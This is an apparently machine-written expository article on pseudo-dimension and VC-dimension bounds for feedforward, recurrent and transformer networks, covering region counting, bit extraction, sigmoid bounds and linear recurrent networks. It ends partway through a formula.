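# Pseudo-dimension as a measure of capacity for sequence models: recurrent networks and transformers of different hidden sizes

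## What is pseudo-dimension, and what does it say about learning?

Pseudo-dimension measures the capacity of a class of real-valued functions. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of high and low values. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs before success on training examples carries over to new ones. David Pollard introduced it in the 1980s as a counterpart to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which applies to functions with only two possible outputs.

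A sequence model is a function that takes an ordered list, such as the words of a sentence or a series of measurements, and returns a prediction. Most neural sequence models are either recurrent networks, which process the list one step at a time and carry a memory forward, or transformers, which let every position use information directly from the others. One of the main settings that determines a model's size is the hidden size d, the number of values a recurrent network keeps in its memory or a transformer keeps for each position. Pseudo-dimension measures the capacity of both kinds of model on the same scale, before any training.

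### From yes/no labels to real values

A hypothesis class is the set of all functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of n inputs if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways of labelling them, it contains a function that gives exactly those labels. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, though it need not shatter every set of that size. For example, the cut-off rules on the number line, which answer yes when x ≥ θ for some θ, have VC dimension 1. They can give either label to a single number, but no cut-off rule answers yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger.

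Pseudo-dimension applies to real-valued functions by giving each input its own threshold and treating an output at or above it as "yes" and an output below it as "no". *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999), a standard textbook, defines it as follows. A class F pseudo-shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if there are real numbers r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every pattern of n zeros and ones, F contains a function f with f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ wherever the pattern has a one and f(xᵢ) < rᵢ wherever it has a zero. The function may change from pattern to pattern, but the inputs and thresholds stay fixed. The pseudo-dimension Pdim(F) is the largest n for which such inputs and thresholds exist, or infinity if there is no largest. Outputs can be arbitrarily close to their thresholds, whereas a variant called the fat-shattering dimension requires a margin.

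The functions f(x) = ax + b have pseudo-dimension at least 2, because they can produce all four patterns of above and below at the inputs 0 and 1 with thresholds 0 and 5, respectively. The constant function 6 is above both thresholds, the constant −1 is below both, and the constant 1 is above at the input 0 and below at the input 1. The remaining pattern needs a slope, and 7x − 1 produces it, with value −1 at the input 0 and 6 at the input 1.

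Functions of the form f(x) = ax + b cannot pseudo-shatter three inputs, whatever the thresholds. Let x₁ < x₂ < x₃. The middle input is a weighted average of the other two, x₂ = λx₁ + (1−λ)x₃, with λ between 0 and 1, so every such function satisfies f(x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1−λ)f(x₃). Let s = λr₁ + (1−λ)r₃ be the same weighted average of the outer thresholds.

- If r₂ ≥ s, the pattern below–above–below is impossible. Being below at both ends forces f(x₂) < s ≤ r₂, so the middle is below as well.
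- If r₂ < s, the pattern above–below–above is impossible. Being above at both ends forces f(x₂) ≥ s > r₂.

The pseudo-dimension is therefore exactly 2. Anthony and Bartlett prove more generally that affine functions of n inputs (weighted sums plus a constant) have pseudo-dimension n + 1, which is also their number of weights, counting the constant.

### Number of weights and capacity

That agreement is special to the affine case. *Neural Network Learning* points out that a network with many layers of linear units still computes a linear combination of its input variables. Such a network can have a million weights and no higher pseudo-dimension than a single linear unit.

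The opposite happens with the family sin(ax), which has only one weight, a, but infinite pseudo-dimension. For any n, it can produce every pattern of outputs above and below zero at the inputs 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, with every threshold set to 0. To get a given pattern, let a be 2π times the binary fraction whose i-th digit is 0 if the i-th output should be above zero and 1 if it should be below, with a final digit 1 added at the end. Multiplying the fraction by the i-th input, 2ⁱ⁻¹, moves the binary point i − 1 places to the right. Whole turns of 2π do not affect the sine, so only the part after the point matters, and it begins with the i-th digit. If that digit is 0, the angle is strictly between 0 and π, where the sine is positive; if it is 1, the angle is strictly between π and 2π, where the sine is negative. For the pattern above–below–above, the digits are 0101, the fraction is 5/16 and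 a = 5π/8, so the sines at 1, 2 and 4 are about 0.92, −0.71 and 1.

This works for every n, so a family with one weight has infinite pseudo-dimension. The weight's binary digits encode the n labels, and evaluating the function at each input recovers one of them. This technique is called bit extraction, and most proofs that a neural network has large capacity use it. This construction depends on exact real arithmetic and on a function that keeps oscillating however large the inputs get. Functions other than sines can cause the same problem. Anthony and Bartlett prove in *Neural Network Learning* that an arbitrarily small change to a network's activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit) can make the VC dimension infinite. They think it unnatural that such a change should affect how networks behave in applications.

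### How many examples a class needs

Suppose a class shatters a set of 1,000 inputs and a learner sees the labels of 500 of them. Whatever those labels are, the class contains functions that match them all and between them produce every possible labelling of the other 500, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the unseen half. A good fit starts to be evidence when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension D can produce at most (em/D)ᴰ patterns of labels on m inputs, for m ≥ D. With D = 10 and m = 1,000, that is at most about 2 × 10²⁴ of some 10³⁰¹ possible patterns, so a random labelling has practically no chance of matching one of them.

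Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to guarantee a given error with a given confidence, whatever distribution the data come from. For a class of yes/no functions, it is proportional to the VC dimension, whether or not some function in the class fits the data perfectly, according to *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025).

For real-valued functions the usual tool is an upper bound, which Akpinar, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, take over from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. Let the outputs lie between 0 and 1, measure error by the squared difference between prediction and label, and let the learner pick a function whose training error is as close as required to the smallest in the class. Then the number of examples needed for an expected error within ε of the best in the class,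 with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

(128/ε²) · [2 · Pdim · ln(34/ε) + ln(16/δ)].

For a class with pseudo-dimension 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the factor in front is 12,800. Inside the bracket, ln(340) is about 5.83, so the capacity term is roughly 116,600, and the confidence term adds less than 6. The product is about 1.5 billion examples. Each unit of pseudo-dimension adds about 149,000 examples, while the 95 per cent confidence requirement adds about 74,000 in total. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the total to about 6.7 billion. Even ε = 0.1 is a lax target on this scale, because a model that always answers ½ has a squared error of at most 0.25.

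Such a number is an upper bound on the examples needed under the worst data distribution, and Akpinar and colleagues got reasonable results from as few as 4,000 training examples. The guarantee is that the learner comes close to the best function the architecture can compute, which may still be a poor one. It also assumes that the learner minimises training error almost exactly. In the construction that Akpinar and colleagues describe, the tolerance for m examples is 8/(3√m), or about 0.00007 for 1.5 billion examples, and the gradient methods used to train networks are not guaranteed to get that close to the minimum. A larger pseudo-dimension weakens the guarantee but does not prove that any particular task will take more data to learn.

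### Why results about VC dimension carry over

Most capacity results for neural networks bound the VC dimension, treating an output above zero as a yes. A short construction shows that these bounds nearly always hold for pseudo-dimension too.

The VC dimension is never larger than the pseudo-dimension. If the signs of a network's outputs can produce every yes/no labelling of some inputs, then the same inputs are pseudo-shattered with all thresholds set to zero. Whether an output of exactly zero counts as yes is a convention that doesn't affect this result.

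For the other direction, suppose a network computes f(x), and add an input y that goes straight to a final yes/no unit. The enlarged network outputs yes when f(x) + wy + b ≥ 0, where w and b are new weights. Suppose the original network pseudo-shatters x₁, …, xₙ with thresholds r₁, …, rₙ. With w = −1 and b = 0, the enlarged network outputs yes on the pair (xᵢ, rᵢ) exactly when f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ, so it can produce every yes/no labelling of the n pairs. The pseudo-dimension of the original network is therefore at most the VC dimension of the enlarged one, which has W + 2 weights if the original has W. Akpinar and colleagues use this step to extend VC bounds to recurrent networks with real-valued outputs.

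Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, go a little further and state that the two dimensions are equal for a fixed architecture. Taken literally, that is slightly too strong. A counterexample is a single hidden unit followed by a linear output, f(x) = c + v · max(0, wx + b). Each such function never both rises and falls, so its sign changes at most once along the line and the VC dimension is 2. The pseudo-dimension is at least 3, because the class pseudo-shatters the inputs 1, 2, 3 with thresholds 1, 2, 3. A function with the values 1.5, 1.5, 4 is above, below and above the thresholds, one with the values 0, 2.5, 2.5 is below, above and below them, and the other six patterns are easier.

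For a network with a linear output unit, the difference between the VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension hardly matters in practice, because two more weights barely change a bound that grows like W log W, where W is the number of weights. The sample-complexity theorem requires outputs between 0 and 1. Anthony and Bartlett show that squashing them into that interval with a function that never decreases cannot raise the pseudo-dimension.

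### Recurrent networks and transformers

The simplest recurrent network reads a sequence x(1), …, x(T) and updates a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, at every step:

h(t) = max(0, A·h(t−1) + B·x(t) + c)

Here A is a d × d matrix, B is a matrix that multiplies the new input, c is a list of d constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. After the last step, a linear unit returns the prediction v·h(T) + u. With d = 1, A = B = 1 and c = 0, a network fed zeros and ones counts the ones. If the input at each step is a single number, the weights are the d² entries of A, the d entries each of B, c and v, and the constant u, so W = d² + 3d + 1, or 10,301 at d = 100. The sequence length T does not affect W because every step uses the same weights.

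A transformer begins by turning each position i into a list z(i) of d numbers, usually the sum of a vector for the symbol at that position and a vector for the position itself. Without the latter the model could not tell most orderings apart. A layer then does two things. Attention lets each position collect information from the others:

s(i, j) = (Q·z(i)) · (K·z(j)) / √d

α(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, j′), summed over all positions j′

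a(i) = Σ α(i, j) V·z(j), summed over all positions j

The matrices Q, K and V are d × d and their entries are weights. The score s(i, j) measures how relevant position j is to position i, the exponentials turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, and a(i) is the resulting weighted average. The layer adds a(i) to z(i) and puts each position separately through a small feed-forward network:

z(i) + a(i) = g(i), and the new z(i) = g(i) + M₂·max(0, M₁·g(i) + b₁) + b₂

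After L layers, a linear unit is applied to the last position and returns v·z(T) + u. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, define the architecture in essentially the same way, but include a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which the equations above omit. They also note that a mask, which stops a position from using information from later ones, does not change their capacity results.

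Softmax attention takes an average weighted by the exponentials of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Multiplying the scores by ten gives the top position more than 99.99 per cent. As the multiplier grows, softmax attention approaches hard attention, in which only the best-scoring positions count. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) uses hard attention because it keeps exponentials out of the proofs, and this choice has a large effect on which bounds can be proved.

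A transformer layer with one set of attention matrices and d × d feed-forward matrices has 5d² + 2d weights, not counting the vectors for symbols and positions. At d = 100, a one-layer transformer with its output unit has 50,301 weights, nearly five times as many as the recurrent network with the same hidden size. This count again does not depend on T. But a recurrent network has to store everything it has read in d numbers, whereas a transformer keeps d numbers for each of its T positions.

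For both recurrent networks and transformers, one example is a whole sequence. A sequence model shatters a set of n complete sequences, each with one output at the end. In the experiments of Akpinar and colleagues, each example is a graph, represented by a table of which vertices are connected. The table is written out as a row of zeros and ones, so a graph with 18 vertices becomes a sequence of 324 entries with a single number as its label. The m in a sample-complexity bound also counts sequences. A model that predicts every next word of a 1,000-word text makes 1,000 predictions, but they don't count as 1,000 examples in the bound because they all come from one text and are not independent. Sequence length affects the pseudo-dimension instead, because longer inputs give the same weights more ways to tell sequences apart.

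### Models that predict the next token

A language model returns a score for each of N tokens (words or pieces of words) in a vocabulary, rather than a single number. The simplest way to use it is to pick the token with the highest score. This is classification with N labels, and neither the VC dimension nor the pseudo-dimension applies to it directly.

The usual substitute is the Natarajan dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs in Natarajan's sense if each input can be given two different candidate labels so that, for every way of choosing one candidate per input, some function in the class makes exactly those choices. With three unfinished sentences and two possible next words for each, the class would have to produce all eight combinations. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. With only two labels in all, it equals the VC dimension, as *Sample Complexity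 of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) notes. The graph dimension uses one reference label per input instead: for every subset of the inputs, some function must match the reference labels on that subset and differ from them on all the other inputs. According to *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes* (2022), the graph dimension is at least the Natarajan dimension and at most 4.67 · log₂(N) times as large, where N is the number of labels. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor is about 73.

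The output layer alone shows how much the vocabulary contributes. It multiplies the final d numbers by each token's list of weights and picks the token with the largest result. *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) gives the Natarajan dimension of this layer as d(N−1) − 1, when d and N are at least 3, there are no added constants and no two tokens share the same weights. For d = 512 and N = 50,000 that is 25,599,487, almost the same as the layer's 25.6 million weights. Doubling the hidden size roughly doubles the dimension. The calculation lets the d numbers take any values, but in a real model they come from the layers below.

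Bounds for one real-valued output are still useful here because choosing between two tokens depends only on the sign of the difference between their scores. Yang and colleagues call the extension from yes/no outputs to many labels standard. The resulting guarantee is again worst-case. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes the Natarajan dimension as determining the sample complexity, up to logarithmic factors, when the data distribution can be anything. The guarantee concerns how often the model picks the wrong token, but standard training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the actual next token.

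Capacity can also be measured by requiring a model to reproduce probabilities exactly. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) defines it as the largest n such that, for any n distinct contexts and any next-token distributions assigned to them, some setting of the weights fits them all. It proves that n is at most W/(N−1). The same output layer has 25.6 million weights. With everything beneath it held fixed, its capacity by this measure is at most 512 contexts, while its Natarajan dimension is over 25 million. The capacity is much smaller because fitting a distribution means matching N − 1 real numbers, rather than choosing between two tokens, and because the fit must be possible for every list of contexts, rather than for one favourable list.

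## How is the pseudo-dimension of a neural network bounded?

The output layer of a language model is linear in its weights, so its capacity has an exact formula. The layers beneath it are not linear, and mathematicians have only upper and lower bounds for them. Proving an upper bound of d requires showing that the network cannot pseudo-shatter any set of more than d inputs, while proving a lower bound of d requires only one set of d inputs that it can pseudo-shatter.

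The methods for both come from feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers once, without memory or attention, and results for recurrent networks and transformers adapt them. The example for all the upper bounds below is a network with 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 55 units each and a single linear output unit. Every hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the max(0, z) of the earlier equations, so it outputs 0 when off and z when on. Counting the output layer, the network has L = 5 layers and U = 221 units. It has W = 9,901 weights: 605 in the first layer, 3,080 in each of the next three and 56 in the last.

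### Counting regions of weight space

An upper bound on the pseudo-dimension comes from fixing m inputs and a threshold for each, then counting the patterns the network can produce as its weights vary. Each setting of the weights produces one pattern, which records whether each output is above or below its threshold. Pseudo-shattering requires all 2ᵐ patterns, so if the weights can produce only fewer for every choice of inputs and thresholds, the pseudo-dimension is below m.

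A single unit max(0, wx + b) with input x = 2 is on when 2w + b > 0, so the line 2w + b = 0 cuts the plane of pairs (w, b) into an "on" half and an "off" half. Each further input adds another line through the origin, so 100 inputs cut the plane into only 200 regions, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns.

In deeper networks the boundaries are curved, and a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 takes over. Suppose there are s polynomials of degree at most p in n variables, with s ≥ n. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, the theorem states that as the variables change, the polynomials can show at most

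2 · (2e·p·s / n)ⁿ

different patterns of signs. For 100 linear expressions in two variables this is about 148,000, far more than the true 200 but nowhere near 2¹⁰⁰. What matters is that the number of polynomials is raised only to the power n, the number of variables.

In the example network, each of the 55 first-layer units computes one expression for each of the m inputs, giving 55m expressions that are linear in the layer's 605 weights. By Warren's theorem, the boundaries where these expressions change sign divide weight space into at most 2(2e · 55m/605)⁶⁰⁵ regions. Within one region, every first-layer unit stays on or stays off for each input, so its output is either 0 or a fixed linear expression in the weights.

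The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so on each region the input to each second-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 2 in the 3,685 weights of the first two layers. Each region then splits into smaller ones on which the second-layer units are also fixed as on or off, and Warren's theorem again bounds how many there are. The degree rises by one at each layer, so after four hidden layers the network's output for each input is a polynomial of degree 5 on each region. Subtracting the input's threshold does not change the degree, so a last use of Warren's theorem bounds the number of above-or-below patterns within a region.

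Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ the number of weights in layers 1 to i together. Multiplying the counts for all the layers shows that a network can pseudo-shatter m inputs only if

2ᵐ ≤ product over i = 1, …, L of 2 · (2e·m·i·kᵢ / Wᵢ)^Wᵢ.

Bartlett and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to (4eLm) raised to the power W₁ + … + W_L. Taking logarithms gives

m ≤ (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eLm).

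The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side only in proportion to log m, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. Each of the L terms in the sum is at most W, so the sum is at most WL, and solving for m gives a pseudo-dimension of O(WL log W). Here O(·) means "at most a constant times", Ω(·) means "at least a constant times", and Θ(·) means both.

For the example network, the sum is 30,801, and the inequality fails when m passes about 780,000. A tighter calculation by Bartlett and colleagues lowers the limit to about 496,000, or 50 labels per weight.

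The factor L comes from counting the same weights repeatedly. A small change to a first-layer weight changes the inputs to every later layer, even if it doesn't switch any unit on or off. The weights of the first layer are therefore counted for all five layers, those of the second layer for four, and those of the output unit for one. Bartlett and colleagues call (W₁ + … + W_L)/W the effective depth. It is 3.1 here, and it would be close to 1 if nearly all the weights were in the last layer.

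The bound has no depth factor for threshold units, which output 1 when their input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Their outputs are constant within a region, so the expressions in each layer involve only that layer's weights. The exponents then add up to W, whatever the depth, and the bound is O(W log W). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same bound for threshold networks without Warren's theorem, by applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma to each unit and multiplying the results.

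### Counting arithmetic operations

Region counting depends on a neat arrangement in layers. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, need much less. Their bound covers any program that takes the weights and the input as exact real numbers and answers yes or no within t steps. A step may be an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, or a jump that depends on a comparison. The VC dimension is then at most

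2W · (2t + log₂ 8e),

which is about 4Wt + 9W. Real-valued outputs cost two extra steps, to subtract the threshold and check the sign.

The proof rewrites the program as a logical formula. Each comparison has two outcomes, so a program that performs t operations has at most 2ᵗ possible paths. Along any path, every computed number is a ratio of two polynomials in the weights and inputs. Each operation at most doubles the degree, so the degree never exceeds 2ᵗ. The program therefore answers "yes" exactly when a formula built from at most 2ᵗ polynomial conditions of degree at most 2ᵗ is true. For m inputs, there are at most m · 2ᵗ polynomials in the W weights, and Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns they can have. The number of conditions and their degree affect the bound only through their logarithms, which are at most t each. The exponent W in Warren's theorem multiplies these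 logarithms, so the bound on the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to W · t.

A feedforward network uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so the number of steps t is roughly 2W and the bound is O(W²). The example network needs just under 20,000 steps, which gives a bound of nearly 800 million, about 1,600 times the figure from region counting. Most of the gap arises because the proof allows for polynomials of degree 2ᵗ, while the true degree in this network is 5.

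Bartlett and colleagues use the formula method more carefully and get a bound of O(WU), where U is the number of units. They describe each unit by which piece of its activation function it is on, given the states of the units before it. For ReLUs, this takes fewer than 2 · 3ᵁ conditions, of degree at most U + 1. The bound for the example network is then about 7.2 million. The O(WU) bound is smaller than O(WL log W) only for networks with fewer than about log W units per layer.

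Counting operations gives a bound even for programs that loop, use a weight many times or multiply two numbers that both depend on the weights. This matters for recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step of a sequence. The activation function also need not be piecewise polynomial. Goldberg and Jerrum give the example of a smooth S-shaped curve equal to 1 − 1/(2z + 2) for z ≥ 0 and 1/(2 − 2z) for z ≤ 0, which can be computed with one comparison and a few arithmetic operations.

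Some programs have a VC dimension proportional to Wt when t is at least W, so no better general bound in terms of W and t is possible. Any improvement has to use the structure of a particular network. The bound also depends on which operations are permitted, and it fails if a program can round a number down to an integer or take a sine in a single step.

### Why exponentials need another tool

For decades the standard activation function was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. No finite sequence of arithmetic operations and comparisons computes it exactly, and weight space cannot be divided into regions where a sigmoid network's output is a polynomial in the weights. Goldberg and Jerrum left open the problem of bounding the capacity of programs that can evaluate an exponential in one step. It was not obvious that a good bound existed, since a single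 sine unit has infinite capacity.

Exponentials are easier to handle than sines because equations that contain exponentials have few solutions. For example, eˣ − ax − b = 0 has at most two solutions, whatever a and b are, because the slope of the left-hand side, eˣ − a, must be zero somewhere between any two solutions, and it is zero at most once. By contrast, the number of solutions of sin(ax) = 0 between 0 and 1 grows without limit as a increases.

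Askold Khovanskii extended this argument to systems of equations in many variables. His theorem covers Pfaffian functions, which are built in a chain where each function's derivative is a polynomial in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it. The exponential is its own derivative, and the sigmoid σ satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so both are Pfaffian. The sine and cosine are each other's derivatives up to sign, so neither can come first in a chain. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) notes that the sine is still Pfaffian on any bounded interval.

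Khovanskii's limit on the number of solutions contains the factor 2^(s(s−1)/2), where s is the number of functions in the chain. In the example above, s = 1 and the full formula gives 2. At s = 10, the factor alone is 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion. Lotz and Natarajan (2026) give a self-contained proof in *Khovanskii's Bézout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*. The proof removes the functions in the chain one at a time and adds an equation of higher degree at each stage.

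Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, use this limit in place of Warren's theorem. They fix the network's output on each of up to W inputs and look at the set of weights that produce those outputs. If B is the largest number of separate pieces such a set can have, the VC dimension of a sigmoid network is at most 2 log₂ B + 16W.

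Each of the W inputs passes through all U units, and each unit adds one exponential per input, so the system has about WU exponentials. Khovanskii's factor makes log₂ B roughly (WU)²/2, which gives a capacity bound of about (WU)². For the example network with sigmoids, the bound is about 4.8 trillion, nearly ten million times the bound with ReLUs. The number of units can grow in proportion to the number of weights, so in terms of W alone the bound is O(W⁴).

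Much of this excess probably comes from the proof. Karpinski and Macintyre suspected that the true factor for q exponentials is of order 2^(q log q), not 2^(q(q−1)/2), and blamed the excess on removing variables one at a time. If they are right, the W⁴ falls to about W² log W. *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions* (Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion without proving it. Its example systems show that the bound grows at the right rate in the degrees of the polynomials, but suggest that it grows far too fast in s. Softmax attention also uses exponentials, so Dooley and colleagues had to use the same tool for transformers.

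### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Lower bounds use bit extraction, the technique behind the infinite capacity of the sine. A ReLU network has to read the digits one after another, and this limits how many it can use. Suppose the aim is to store these twelve labels in three weights, each with four binary digits:

| Weight | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0.6875 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
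| a₂ = 0.375 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₃ = 0.8125 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number a₁ is 0.1011 in binary, or 11/16. There are twelve inputs, one for each cell of the table. Each input consists of three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, which are 1 for the chosen row and 0 elsewhere, and four numbers y₁, …, y₄ that mark the column in the same way. The network computes the label in three stages.

1. It computes b = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, which is the weight for the chosen row.
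2. It reads the first digit of b, which is 1 if b is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Since b is always a multiple of 1/16, two ReLUs do this exactly: the digit is max(0, 16b − 7) − max(0, 16b − 8). Replacing b by 2b minus the digit moves the next digit to the front, and the network repeats the step until it has all four.
3. It adds up max(0, yᵢ + digitᵢ − 1) over the four positions. Only the marked column can contribute, so the sum is the label.

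For the first row and third column, b starts at 0.6875. The first digit is 1 and b becomes 0.375, the second is 0 and b becomes 0.75, and the third is 1. In the last stage only the third term is positive, and the output is 1. To produce any other table, only a₁, a₂ and a₃ need to change. The network can therefore produce all 4,096 labellings of the twelve inputs, and setting every threshold to ½ shows that its pseudo-dimension is at least 12.

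Each additional row needs one more weight, while the part of the network that reads digits stays the same size. So n weights of q digits each can store nq labels, in a network with about n weights plus a multiple of q, and a number of layers proportional to q. If q is proportional to the depth L and n to the number of weights W, the capacity is Ω(WL). If depth is unlimited, n and q can both be proportional to W, and the capacity is Ω(W²). Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, use this method to shatter n² inputs with 19n − 13 weights, using threshold and linear units. At n = 100, that is 10,000 inputs with 1,887 weights.

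The network built by Bartlett and colleagues reads the digits in blocks. To read two digits at once, a layer checks in parallel which quarter of the interval from 0 to 1 contains b. The value 0.6875 is in the third quarter, so its first two binary digits are 1 and 0. A block of r digits takes five layers and about (r + 11) · 2ʳ weights. By their formulas, a network that reads one digit at a time can shatter 200,000 inputs (5,000 weights of 40 digits) with 6,282 weights and 203 layers. A network that reads four digits at a time needs 7,662 weights but only 53 layers. The best block length is about half of log₂(W/L), which gives a capacity of Ω(WL log(W/L)).

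Bit extraction cannot do better than this. The last bit of a q-bit integer alternates between 0 and 1 as the integer increases, switching 2^q − 1 times in all. A ReLU network with W weights in L layers computes a piecewise linear function with at most about (CW/L)^L pieces, where C is a constant, so q is at most O(L log(W/L)).

These results apply to an architecture built specifically to prove them, with most of its weights near the input. An ordinary network with the same number of weights W and layers L may have less capacity. The stored weights also need as many digits as the table has columns, which for deep networks is far more than practical number formats provide.

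### Thresholds, ReLUs and sigmoids

The second and third columns of the table below leave out constant factors. The last column gives the upper bound for the network with 9,901 weights, for each type of hidden unit.

| Hidden units | Largest capacity proved | Upper bound | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W | 144,000 |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W | 496,000 |
| Piecewise quadratic, such as max(0, z)² | WL log(W/L) | WL log W + WL² | 563,000 |
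| Sigmoid | W² | (WU)², up to W⁴ | 4.8 trillion |

For threshold networks with W weights, the bound is Θ(W log W). Maass (1994), in *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension*, proved the lower bound for every depth of at least three layers, even when all inputs are 0 or 1. For ReLU networks, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the number of layers L is nearly as large as W. If the activation function has quadratic pieces, the polynomial degree can double at every layer, so its logarithm grows with L, which adds a WL² term to the upper bound.

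The pseudo-dimension bounds also imply limits on how well a network can approximate other functions. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, consider a family of target functions in which the logarithm of the number of functions distinguishable at accuracy ε grows like ε^(−α). For the hardest function in the family, a network's average error cannot shrink faster than W^(−1/α) with threshold units or (LW)^(−1/α) with ReLUs, apart from logarithmic factors. For activations with polynomial pieces of degree 2 or more, they prove only the weaker limit W^(−2/α).

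The capacity of sigmoid networks is known only to lie between order W² and order W⁴. The lower bound comes from Koiran and Sontag's network of threshold and linear units. A sigmoid with very large weights acts almost like a threshold, and one with very small weights is almost linear, so sigmoids can imitate both kinds of unit on any finite set of inputs, with at most twice as many weights. Koiran and Sontag's network has a depth proportional to W. ReLU networks of that depth also reach W², and no proof yet gives sigmoid networks a higher order. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes the larger upper bounds to the current limits of the mathematics. One special case supports this explanation. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a bound close to W for two-layer sigmoid networks whose inputs are integers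 in a limited range.

The same uncertainty applies to how many units a sigmoid network needs to look up the x-th of n stored bits. Each unit receives the stored bits only as a weighted sum, which is constant when the bits are fixed, so it acts as one adjustable weight per unit. A lookup network with U units therefore has U adjustable weights and shatters the n possible values of x. By Karpinski and Macintyre's bound, n is at most of order U⁴, so U must be at least of order n^(1/4). Networks with about √n units can do the task, which corresponds to a capacity of U². *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) raises the lower bound to n/log n units for two-layer networks, but for deeper ones n^(1/4) had been the best.

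That work also suggests that exponentials add some power. About √(n log n) units are enough for a sigmoid network to decide whether two n-bit strings share an odd number of ones, while a ReLU network needs at least about n/log n. This comparison covers only the number of units for one task, and it leaves open whether any sigmoid network has a capacity above the order of W².

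## How does the capacity of a recurrent network grow with hidden size and sequence length?

The capacity of a recurrent network grows with the sequence length T, even though the number of weights does not. The growth rate depends on the activation function of the hidden units. With linear units, capacity grows with the logarithm of T. With ReLUs, it grows in proportion to Td², where d is the hidden size, up to a logarithmic factor.

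### One weight, many steps

The smallest recurrent network has one hidden unit and one weight, a. It starts from h(0) = 0 and computes

h(t) = a·h(t−1) + x(t).

After T steps its output is

h(T) = x(1)·a^(T−1) + x(2)·a^(T−2) + … + x(T).

For a fixed sequence, this is a polynomial in a of degree at most T − 1, so the output can cross a given threshold at most T − 1 times as a varies over the real numbers. If m sequences each have their own threshold, there are at most m(T − 1) crossing points in total, and the above-or-below pattern cannot change between neighbouring crossing points. The crossing points and the intervals they create therefore give at most 2m(T − 1) + 1 patterns, whereas pseudo-shattering requires 2ᵐ.

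At T = 1,000, shattering fifteen sequences would require 32,768 patterns, but at most 29,971 are possible, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 14. At T = 1,000,000, this bound rises only to 25.

Some growth does take place. Four steps are enough for the single weight to shatter two sequences, with both thresholds at 0:

| Input sequence | Output at a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
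| 0, 0, 1, −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, −4.5, 5.75, −1.875 | −1.875 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 1.875 |

The four values of a give the patterns below–below, below–above, above–below and above–above. The same construction works for any m if T is at least 2ᵐ. A polynomial of degree T − 1 can take any values at T chosen points, so we can assign a value of a to each pattern and choose m input sequences whose polynomials have the signs the patterns require at those values. At T = 1,000 the pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 9.

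### Linear networks of any hidden size

DasGupta and Sontag, in *Sample Complexity for Learning Recurrent Perceptron Mappings*, solve the linear case for every hidden size. They were motivated by signal processing, where inputs are very long. An ordinary linear classifier on T inputs needs a number of examples proportional to T, and they wanted to know how many fewer a recurrent structure needs.

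Most weights of a linear recurrent network are redundant. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the input k steps before the end has the coefficient v·Aᵏ·B, where A is the d × d recurrent weight matrix. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aᵈ is a linear combination of lower powers of A. Each coefficient after the first d is therefore a fixed linear combination of the d coefficients before it. The first d coefficients and the d multipliers in that combination determine all the others, so the network's output depends on only 2d numbers, even though A alone has d² entries.

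DasGupta and Sontag prove that the VC dimension of this class is at most T and at most

18d + 4d · log₂(T − d + 1),

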